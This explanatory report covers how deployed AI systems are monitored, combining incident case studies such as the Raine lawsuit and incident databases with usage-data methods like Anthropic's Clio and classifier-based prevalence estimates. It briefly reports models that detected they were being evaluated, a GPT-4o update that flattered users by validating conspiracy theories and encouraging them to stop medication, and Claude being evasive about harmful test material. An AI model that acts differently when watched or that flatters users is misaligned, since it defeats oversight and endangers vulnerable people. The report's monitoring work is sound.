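# Combining incident case studies with usage data to monitor deployed AI systems

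## Two kinds of evidence about AI systems in use

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, or of its effects on people, after the system has gone into real use. It uses two kinds of evidence: step-by-step reconstructions of single failures from records, and statistics computed from the records of millions of ordinary uses.

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT provides an example of each kind of evidence. Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using it regularly for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents sued the company. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, his conversations moved from geometry and chemistry to loneliness in late autumn and then to suicide, and his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. This is one side's account, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental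 health-related work* (2026) cautions that first filings in such suits often leave out relevant circumstances. Tech Justice Law, a legal group, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

The other kind of evidence is usage data, such as the figures on a dashboard. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% have conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially because such conversations are extremely rare, so small changes in how they are measured can have a large effect on the result.

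The Raine conversations may show an investigator how a homework tool became a confidant, where the replies went wrong, and which safeguards worked, but not how many other users are on the same path. The weekly percentages help estimate that number and whether it is rising, but they don't show how events unfolded for any user. They also don't measure how often ChatGPT answers badly, which is the failure the lawsuit alleges. The 0.15% is the share of users who show signs of distress, however ChatGPT responded. For bad answers about self-harm in real traffic, OpenAI gives an estimated 65% reduction after an update but not the original rate.

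The same records can provide both kinds of evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 messages in the Raine conversations as self-harm content. In a company-wide count, these are 377 among billions of messages, but reading them in order, with dates, shows whether they became more frequent and more severe. In describing later work on ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that some risk becomes clear only over time, from signals scattered across otherwise ordinary messages.

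### The basic terms

Telemetry, or usage data, means the records a system produces automatically in use, such as conversations, actions and ratings, and the statistics analysts compute from them. The 377 flags and the 0.15% are both telemetry. Both depend on a fallible classifier, an automatic judge (often itself a language model) that marks whether a record shows a given behaviour.

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, starts deleting a company's customer records, that is an incident even if an engineer stops it in time.

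A case study reconstructs one incident, or a few, in detail to learn what happened and why. In *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?*, the political scientist John Gerring (2004) defines it more narrowly, as an intensive study of a single unit that aims at understanding a larger class of similar units. He also points out that one unit at one moment offers no evidence about causes, since nothing varies. By that standard, a single alarming screenshot is nearly worthless as an explanation, whereas a log of seven months permits comparisons. The Raines' lawyers, for example, allege that OpenAI loosened its guidance on suicide and self-harm in February 2025 and that Adam's use climbed steeply afterwards. The inference that one caused the other is weak, because other things may have changed in his life that month. Telemetry from similar users could help test it. If the guidance drove the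 change, their use should also have risen at about the same date, and if it did not, the explanation looks doubtful.

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a given harm to occur, and it is the denominator of a rate. Ten collisions (an invented number) in ten thousand driverless-car trips is a rate a thousand times higher than ten collisions in ten million trips. Prevalence is the share of all conversations, users or trips in which a given thing occurs. By February 2026, OpenAI put its exposure at more than 900 million users a week. If the earlier prevalence of 0.15% still held, that small share would be about 1.35 million people a week.

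Triangulation means checking a finding against a different kind of evidence, whose errors should be independent of those in the original evidence. Suppose a classifier reports fewer harmful replies after an update. Running the classifier again would do little to confirm this. User complaints submitted through a separate channel are a better check, because whatever misleads the classifier probably doesn't affect them.

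### Why tests before release are not enough

Much of what regulators know about AI risk comes from tests that developers run before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) explains why monitoring has to continue after release. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same model may respond differently to the same input, so one good result does not guarantee the next. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what a system can do depends on its context, the prompts it receives and the tools that others connect to it, and that methods for foreseeing misuse remain immature.

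Tests can also miss failures because they are rare. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations. A test of 1,000 typical conversations would have about a one in a thousand chance of including it. With 900 million weekly users holding one conversation each, the same failure would occur about 900 times a week.

Testers get around this by choosing hard conversations, as OpenAI does, but the resulting error rate describes those conversations and not ordinary traffic, as the company says. The product also changes. On one such set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders scored the August 2025 version of GPT-5 at 27% compliant with the behaviour the company wanted, and the updated version that October at 92%. Anyone still citing the August result in November would have been describing a system that most users no longer had. This update improved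 the model's behaviour, but later ones may not.

### The state of monitoring

The publication by Rao and colleagues, which carries the number NIST AI 800-4, is the fullest survey of the practice so far. NIST is the US standards agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Alongside the workshops its staff reviewed the literature, starting from 23 papers and ending with 87. They then sorted what people had said and written into six categories of monitoring:

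- functionality (does the system continue to work as intended?)
- operations (is the service consistent across its infrastructure?)
- human factors (is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?)
- security (can it withstand attack and misuse?)
- compliance (does it follow the relevant laws and rules?)
- large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?)

Harm to a chatbot's user falls mostly under human factors, a category that seems to get different amounts of attention in practice and in research. It took up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that human factors are underexplored.

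Their central finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are "nascent". Many organisations monitor, but few can point to a method that someone has shown to work. Participants had complaints about both kinds of evidence. One objected that incident monitoring is "so dependent on news coverage", which means that failures journalists don't hear about may never be recorded. Participants also thought that the field makes too little use of the telemetry it already has. They brought up the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get rather than where the answer is likely to be. This applies to both kinds of evidence, since newsworthy deaths and the numbers a logging system happens to produce are both easy to find.

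NIST AI 800-4 records expert opinion. It does not measure how often monitoring misses problems or give a procedure for combining incidents with telemetry.

An earlier paper, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), does argue for combining the two kinds of evidence. It distinguishes three types of data. Integration data, usually held by the companies that host models, cover which businesses and sectors have built a given model into their products. Usage data, held mostly by application developers, cover what people do with those products. Incident and impact data cover the harm itself, and come from reports, surveys of affected people and economic indicators. The paper uses "interconnected" monitoring to mean linking these data to one another, and then linking the result to specific remedies.

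Suppose an investigation establishes that an AI hiring system marked down an applicant because of her name. That finding alone covers only one employer. If integration data show that many companies screen applications with the same system, the same fault may be turning the same people away at all of them, and the system's developer, rather than one personnel department, should fix it. Without the investigation, the integration data would show that the system was widely used, but not that it marked down applicants because of their names.

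Stein and colleagues base their proposal on practices in older industries. The US Food and Drug Administration connects individual doctors' observations with effects across the population, and can then add a warning label or, in extreme cases, withdraw a drug. Transport safety boards investigate single accidents, and their work has sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. This suggests that the benefits of investigation depend on institutions that can act on the results. The paper lists obstacles to the proposal, including users' privacy, commercial secrecy, and models that anyone can download and run on private hardware, where no central host can monitor their use. It is a position paper, and its case rests more on analogy than on any trial with AI.

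### Where the idea of mixing methods comes from

Social scientists worked on this problem long before chatbots existed. The best-known formulation of triangulation comes from the sociologist Norman Denzin's *The Research Act* (1970), which distinguished four types, based on using different data, investigators, theories or methods. The reasoning is that every method has its own distortions, so a finding supported by several methods is less likely to be the product of any one method's distortions.

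Programme evaluators, who assess whether schemes in schools, clinics or welfare offices do what they should, adopted the idea but found it too narrow. When they combined interviews with statistics, they often wanted something other than confirmation. In 1989 Jennifer Greene, Valerie Caracelli and Wendy Graham reviewed published studies of this kind and identified five purposes for mixing methods. Researchers still use this classification, according to *How to Construct a Mixed Methods Research Design* (Schoonenboom and Johnson, 2017).

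Triangulation, in this scheme, means looking for agreement between results from different methods. Complementarity means using one method to clarify or fill out the results of the other, as when an analyst reads some of the conversations behind the 0.15% figure to see what they contain. Development means using the results of one method to design the other, as when an analyst finds a pattern in one reconstructed conversation and searches all the rest for it. Initiation means looking for contradictions. A safety team with a falling failure rate and a growing number of lawsuits would ask how both could be accurate. Expansion means using different methods for different parts of the inquiry, such as telemetry to measure how often a driverless car brakes hard and interviews to learn how pedestrians react to it.

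Agreement is thus one of five aims, and *Beyond integration*, a recent paper on mixed methods, warns against treating it as the universal one. A monitoring team should know which aim it has, because triangulation needs two methods that err independently, whereas development deliberately makes one method depend on the other. If investigators write a search query from the Raine conversations and it returns a thousand similar ones, they have learned something about how common the pattern is, but they have not confirmed their explanation of why Adam Raine died, because the query would have carried over any mistake in their reading of the conversations.

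### Three orders of work

Much of this depends on the order in which a team does the work. Schoonenboom and Johnson distinguish sequential designs, in which one component follows the other, from concurrent ones. They separately consider whether the second component depends on the results of the first. These distinctions give three possible arrangements for monitoring.

A team can begin with individual cases and then count how often similar failures occur. OpenAI did a version of this in testing. It built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, selected because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on them. A team that works this way knows what it is counting, but it may count only the kinds of failure it has already noticed.

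Monitoring can also begin with statistics and then turn to cases. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to infer from a public incident database what phase driverless-car incidents had reached. Their results matched California's mandatory reports at little better than chance. Experts who read the same data found boundaries between phases that the statistics had missed. Starting with statistics keeps news coverage from determining which cases analysts read, provided that the statistics have captured the failure.

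The two kinds of evidence can also be gathered in parallel. While OpenAI was measuring ChatGPT's replies in real traffic in 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental-health situations, and the company says their judgement was in line with the improvement in the traffic figures. The agreement is loose, because the two comparisons used different baselines. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, while the traffic figures show a drop of 65% to 80% from the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Nor were the two measurements fully independent, since OpenAI had outside clinicians review the definitions behind its traffic figures, so a blind spot in those definitions could affect both. *Principles, Scope, and Limitations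 of the Methodological Triangulation* lists a difficulty that applies here: when two methods give similar results, it is hard to tell what each one contributed.

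## Collecting incident reports and reading them correctly

Before an AI failure appears on any public list, someone has to notice it, connect it to an AI system and have a reason to report it. An editor or official then has to accept the report. Some kinds of failure pass all four steps easily and others almost never do, so analysts who use these lists need to know how entries get onto them.

### From failure to report

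People notice sudden, visible events more readily than gradual harm. A robotaxi that drives into floodwater attracts attention at once, but a chatbot that slowly replaces someone's friends may never cause an obvious incident. Automatic monitors catch only some of what people miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, and the share may be quite different for harm to users. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when harm is spread thinly over many people, the provider may be unable to detect it and has to rely on those people to report it.

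The person affected then has to suspect the AI. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether a manager or a program made the decision. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a digest of new entries in the AI Incident Database, lists an allegation that hiring tools from the company Eightfold AI secretly scored applicants for employers. If the allegation is true, those applicants couldn't have reported the scoring because they didn't know about it. People can also blame AI for things it didn't do. Many entries concern images that someone has identified as AI-generated without proof, so their titles include the word "purportedly".

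Even people who know that an AI system has failed them may see no point in reporting it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that informal complaints worked so well in this case because the fault seemed to affect everyone and produced screenshots that were funny or shocking enough to share. A dull error that affects a small group of users lacks both advantages. Shame probably keeps other failures private, especially those involving sex, fraud or mental illness, and a company that discovers its own failure may not report it for fear of lawsuits.

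The record also depends on what editors can find and read. For one early set of incidents, contributors to the AI Incident Database opened the promising links in the top three pages of Google results. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, current editors Atherton and McGregor (2026) still expect the database to contain too many spectacular events, prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language stories, and too few harms that affect marginalised groups, happen inside private organisations or look like ordinary administration.

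One editor's curiosity can also affect which incidents a database records. When reports of AI-generated videos appeared around Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. As a result, 14 of the 25 entries on political influence that the database added from May to July concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurs there.

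Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 street collisions and 1,000 cases of unfair automated scoring occur in a year. If people notice 90% of the collisions, attribute 90% of those to the AI and report half of the rest, and editors record half of the reports, about 200 collisions reach the database. If the same four rates for unfair scoring are 20%, 20%, 10% and 50%, two cases reach it. A reader would conclude that collisions were a hundred times as common, even though both were equally common.

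### What the main sources accept

Human editors compile the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Atherton and McGregor ask five questions about each submission. Did a specific event occur? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the event, so that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it? Did someone suffer harm or come credibly close to it? Does at least one source support the essentials? The database records public allegations and does not rule on them, so a yes to all five questions doesn't mean that the editors have established the facts.

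Near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot moving dangerously is an incident if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This rule is sensible for an archive of failures, but it leaves out most cases where built-in safeguards worked, so readers can't use the archive to work out how often they do.

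The requirement for a specific event excludes much of the slow and diffuse harm left after the earlier steps. The editors file a statistical study of a biased system as an "issue" if it identifies no individual cases. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called their definition of an incident "eventy" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* and described the backlog of issues it had created. The guide also excludes most forecasts, laboratory demonstrations and service outages.

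The archive held more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. It added 148 incidents from May through July of that year, though many of them had happened earlier.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, maintains a much larger list that software compiles from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and everything else. An incident is an event that has led to harm, directly or indirectly, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to harm.

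The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 around 1 December. This implies growth of about 33 a day, roughly twenty times the recent pace of the AI Incident Database.

Much of that difference comes from the rules. The OECD list for 1 December counts as hazards both a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse and an announcement by Nvidia and SpaceX of a data centre in orbit. A cyberattack on Canadian government networks seems to appear twice, once on its own and once combined with a British test on a simulated network.

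The two lists also handle later developments differently. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that anything published later is likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit filed a year after a death could therefore become a second entry in the OECD's list, whereas the AI Incident Database would attach it to the original entry.

AI companies publish a third kind of record, about misuse they have detected on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Its investigators can see what attackers asked the model to do, which journalists rarely can. But Anthropic says it chose the most "notable and novel" cases and that they aren't typical. They also include only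 attackers the company caught. With one exception, none of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos models. The cases alone can't show whether this is because those models have better safeguards, fewer attackers had access to them, or misuse of them was harder to detect.

User complaints come closest to everyday experience, but companies collect them unevenly. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that some developers have no channel for reporting harm and that existing forms don't always include a question about what happened. Researchers therefore turn to social media. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support seemed to increase substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. An observer could have spotted the change almost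 as it happened, but could not have told from the posts what share of all users sought such support or whether the new model caused the increase.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a more deliberate way to collect complaints, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a specific AI system report their experiences with it. An administrator, which could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body, combines the reports over time to find patterns. The administrator also links certain patterns to action.

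For example, clinicians might report errors by an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. One wrong note could be a fluke, but if many reports involve medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and ask the supplier to fix the fault. An incident database would probably never record the individual errors, because most would do no visible harm and none would make the news.

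The proposal differs from existing databases mainly in that it covers a single system, so its reports can be compared with one another. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that meets their full definition, so the evidence for the proposal comes from related practices. As with existing databases, the people who report are self-selected, and an administrator needs a baseline to tell whether a harm is unusually frequent.

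### What a story contains that a count leaves out

Incident reports are biased, but they preserve details that statistics discard, such as the sequence of events. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) for February to April describes an apparently AI-generated alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that prompted staff to consider intravenous fluids for a patient on dialysis. A clinician intervened before the fluids could do harm. In a table of alerts, this might be one false alarm among thousands, but the report shows that the alert influenced a treatment decision and that the last safeguard was a person who knew something about the patient.

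An event that looks harmless in the data can be serious in context. In March 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A search of the car's records for collisions would miss this incident because the car hit nobody. An analyst would have to know about the ambulance to see why the stop mattered.

Some consequences happen entirely outside the system. The same roundup includes the case of a Tennessee woman who reportedly spent months in jail after facial recognition wrongly linked her to a fraud in North Dakota. The software's log might show a search and a match, but the arrest and jail term are recorded in police and court files, which the developer doesn't hold.

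A database entry is only a starting point for this kind of reading. Its description is usually about 500 characters long, and Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to read the attached reports and separate allegations from official findings. They also point out that a company's account may be authoritative about what the company did and still protect it from blame.

### Comparing reports with other reports

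None of these sources comes with a measure of exposure, so an analyst can't turn their counts into rates without other data. Drug regulators have long faced the same difficulty, because they receive reports of patients who fell ill after taking a medicine but often don't know how many people took it. One of their methods is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one product's reports that mention a given harm with the same share for all other products in the same reporting system:

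ratio = (a / A) / (b / B)

Here A is the number of reports about the product, a is the number of those that mention the harm, and B and b are the same counts for the other products. For example, if 40 of 400 reports about one chatbot mention dangerous medical advice, and 60 of 3,000 reports about other chatbots do, the shares are 10% and 2%, so the ratio is 5. This easily meets a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which calls for a closer look when the ratio is at least 2 and rests on three or more reports, with a statistical test to rule out chance.

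A ratio of 5 does not mean that the chatbot is five times as dangerous. Suppose it has 100 million users and the others have 50 million between them (also invented numbers). It then has 0.4 reports of dangerous advice per million users, a third of the others' rate of 1.2. Its ratio is high because its users report other problems less often than the others' users do.

The ratio can also change when the amount of harm stays the same. If the company fixes a billing fault and 200 complaints about it disappear, the share rises from 40 in 400 to 40 in 200 and the ratio doubles to 10. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) should be read with similar care. It sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, so one theme's share can shrink because another theme has grown.

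Publicity is the most serious problem for AI, because a few companies get much of the attention. Suppose 8 of the chatbot's 400 reports mention dangerous advice. That is 2%, the same as for its competitors, so the ratio is 1. A newspaper then publishes a story about a patient who followed the chatbot's advice and nearly died. Thirty-two other users recognise their own experience, some of it a year old, and report it. Now 40 of 432 reports mention the harm and the ratio is 4.6, although the chatbot's behaviour hasn't changed. The new reports may all be true. They show that the harm was under-reported before, and it may still be under-reported for the competitors.

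To help detect this, an analyst should record when each event happened as well as when the report arrived, and check whether the ratio was already high before the story appeared. A burst of new reports about old events suggests that publicity prompted them. Comparing the product with others that people use for the same purpose also helps, but a harm that is equally common in every chatbot will still give a ratio of about 1, however serious it is.

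Editors' choices can produce a signal in incident data as easily as newspaper coverage can. In the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, nearly all those about Kosovo concern political influence, compared with fewer than one in ten of the rest. This roughly tenfold difference reflects Atherton's decision to search the Kosovan press. Changes in record-keeping can also produce signals. Atherton and McGregor note that merging two names for the same company changes its count, and that a product may keep its name while the technology behind it changes.

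### Estimating how many incidents are missing

The second method, capture-recapture, estimates how many incidents nobody listed. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked. For incidents, two lists replace the two catches.

For example, if one list has 50 incidents, another has 40, and 20 appear on both, the first list contains half of the second. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should also contain half of all incidents, which puts the total at 100. The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. Together the lists contain 70 different incidents, so the estimate implies that 30 are missing from both.

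The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists compiled from news violate this assumption. Suppose that 200 incidents occurred and newspapers covered only 100. Two lists drawn at random from the covered incidents, with 50 and 40 entries, would share about 20. The formula would then give 50 × 40 / 20 = 100, which misses the 100 incidents that newspapers didn't cover because they could not appear on either list.

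The estimate gets worse when some incidents are widely reported. Suppose 30 of the covered incidents are national stories that both lists include, and the other 70 are local. The first list includes 20 of the local stories and the second includes 10, with about three on both by chance. The overlap is now 33, and the estimate falls to about 61. Because the lists together contain 57 different incidents, an analyst would conclude that only about four are missing, when the true number in this invented example is 143.

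Using the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor as the two lists would therefore probably give too low a total. MIT's incident tracker can't serve as the second list, because it applies a language model to reports from the AI Incident Database. Comparing the two would show an almost complete overlap and suggest that hardly anything was missing. Insurance claims, hospital records or complaints sent directly to a company would be better second lists, as long as they didn't mostly follow news coverage.

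Other errors push the estimate up. If the analyst misses five of the 20 shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the total rises from 100 to 133. Lists that focus on different languages or countries will also have too few incidents in common, which also inflates the total. Before calculating, the analyst has to apply one definition of an incident to both lists, remove duplicates and match the entries by hand. Even then, a total from two news-based lists is best read as a rough minimum for the kind of incident that news can capture.

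### What other industries learned about reporting

Analysis can't recover incidents that nobody reported, so the design of the reporting system matters too. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. They found that reporting systems usually either help an industry learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them. Few do both, because a person who expects a fine has little reason to volunteer information.

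Aviation deals with this by separating the reporting system from the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates US airlines, but NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power over airlines and can offer reporters anonymity and some legal protection. Wei and Heim regard the system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Regulators may also have a motive to discourage reports that make their own work look bad, and an agency outside the regulatory system is less likely to have that motive.

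Pesticide monitoring suggests who should report AI incidents. Knowledge of pesticide harm is scattered among farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, so the US collects reports from all of them. Knowledge of AI failures is probably scattered too. A chatbot's developer may have a record of the conversation, a family may know what happened next, and a hospital may know the diagnosis.

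Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or vague reporting duties can swamp a system with poor reports or discourage people from reporting at all. They recommend starting with compulsory reports for a narrow class of severe events, as the EU and California now do in different ways, and voluntary reports for the rest. Analysts should take such reporting rules into account when they read the results, because reports may multiply after a new duty or a promise of anonymity even if the technology has become safer.

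The evidence for these designs has limits. Wei and Heim chose industries whose reporting systems were already well established, and they relied largely on existing literature. Their comparison shows what lasting systems look like, but it can't show which features made them last because it includes no failed systems.

Medicine has the clearest record of testing warnings from reports against statistics. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System accepts reports from anyone, and an unusual number for one vaccine is a reason to investigate. Dai and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. In 2021, reports involved young men in particular, often within days of a second dose. Large studies of health records then compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people and confirmed that certain vaccines raised the risk, though myocarditis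 remained rare. Researchers knew from the reports which group to examine, and the effect would have been much harder to see in an average over all ages.

Case reports and lawsuits linked Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, to birth defects, and its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983. But about 3% of all babies have a major birth defect, so if a million pregnant women take a harmless drug, about 30,000 will have a child with one, and many may sincerely blame the drug. Studies that compared women who had taken Bendectin with women who hadn't found no increase in risk, and in 2013 US regulators approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name. Incident reports about a chatbot with 900 million weekly users present the same difficulty, because some of those users will suffer a crisis in any given week whether or not the chatbot contributed to it.

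## Measuring rare failures in usage data

Unlike incident reports, usage data measure exposure. A company that stores its chatbot's conversations can count them exactly, but no staff could read them all to find out how many went wrong. Analysts therefore have a language model assign a few labels to each conversation in a sample, then count the labels. This works well for common things, such as requests for help with code. But when a failure occurs once in ten thousand conversations, mistakes in the labels can easily outnumber the failures.

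### How conversations become counts

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An analyst first chooses conversations, usually at random, so that shares in the sample estimate shares in all traffic. A language model then answers fixed questions about each conversation. It answers some with a short summary, such as what the user wanted, and others with a category or score, such as the conversation's language or how worrying it is on a scale of 1 to 5.

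Clio next groups the summaries by similarity. An embedding model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then picks a set number of central points and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It moves each point to the middle of its group, reassigns the summaries, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Claude reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description for it. There may be thousands of groups, so Claude also arranges them under broader headings.

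Clio discards detail each time it summarizes or groups conversations. In an example from a public collection of conversations, a user wanted a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio's summary mentioned digital marketing instead of video marketing. Clio then put the conversation in a group about social media captions, which it placed under social media content and then under digital marketing strategies. These categories are enough to rank the uses of a chatbot. A monitoring team usually also needs to know how the chatbot replied, and it has to write a question about the replies before the Clio run begins.

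An analyst can get numbers from this process in two ways. The size of a group shows how common a topic is, even if nobody thought to look for it. A question with fixed answers works as a classifier, which the analyst can use to count a behaviour defined in advance.

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's steps by hand and found them accurate enough for ordinary purposes. Reviewers read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries correct. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. The team also generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category. On a second set about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%, partly because Claude was evasive about such material, both when writing the test conversations and when sorting them. Error rates of 6% and 16% hardly affect a list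 of the most popular uses, but they are 600 and 1,600 times the rate of a failure that makes up 0.01% of traffic.

Clio also removes detail to protect privacy. It drops any group with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for personal information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automatic auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. But a failure that affects only three people is dropped along with its group. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore removes the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. In one such investigation, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and staff could see the abuse only from the similarity between accounts.

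### What this method can miss

Tamkin and colleagues describe three limits of Clio. It covers only conversations, so it can't show what users did afterwards. It can't prove that a behaviour is absent, because the results may miss the behaviour if an error occurs at any step or a user deliberately hides what they are doing. It is also unsuited to finding a single case of extreme misuse, since it looks for patterns across many conversations.

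Sampling makes single cases even harder to find. If a failure occurs once in 5 million conversations (an illustrative figure), a random sample of one million has about an 18% chance of containing at least one example, since 1 − (1 − 1/5,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.18. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 15 million conversations, and one example would still be too few to form a group.

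### What developers have built since

Anthropic renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a trial with outside research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received counts and group descriptions but never saw the conversations.

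One lesson from the trial was that asking Claude to identify a problem in every conversation will overstate how often things go wrong, because Claude will find one each time, however trivial. Anthropic advises researchers to include "nothing notable" as a possible answer, or to run a separate classifier first and group only the conversations it flags. The company withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading descriptions. It also warns that descriptions sometimes assume the worst, partly because its instructions encourage Claude to name harm clearly.

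*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford results. The researchers found some friction between user and chatbot in 49.7% of conversations, but couldn't follow how it developed in any one conversation because they had group-level data. Before sharing the data, Anthropic had removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. That removal matters little when measuring something that happens in half of all conversations. But 5% of conversations is 500 times as many as contain a failure that occurs once in 10,000, so a similar removal could take out most examples of a rare, severe failure.

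*Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the output. This protects users better than Clio's checks, which have no such guarantee. It also makes the system poor at finding a single extreme conversation, because the output must be nearly the same whether or not that conversation is in the data.

### Why most flags can be false

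To count a rare failure, an analyst needs a classifier with known error rates. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1,000 of its 10 million conversations, or 1 in 10,000. A classifier with 90% recall would flag 900 of those failures. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it would also flag 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
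| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 10,899 flagged conversations, 900 are real failures, a precision of about 8%. A reviewer would have to read about twelve flagged conversations to find one failure. A dashboard that presented the flag rate as the prevalence would show 0.109%, nearly eleven times the true figure of 0.01%.

The classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless conversations, but there are so many of these that the 0.1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the failures. Catching every failure would raise precision only to 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to 47%.

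Social media companies face the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. The system uses a language model to label content and estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. The team writes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable. They also distrust sudden rises, since false positives inflate the estimate of a rare violation. When an alert goes off, they relabel the same items and have experts check the most influential ones before accepting that anything has changed.

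### Correcting the flag rate

If analysts know how often a classifier errs, they can work backwards from the flag rate to the prevalence. Flags come from failures that the classifier catches and from harmless records that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

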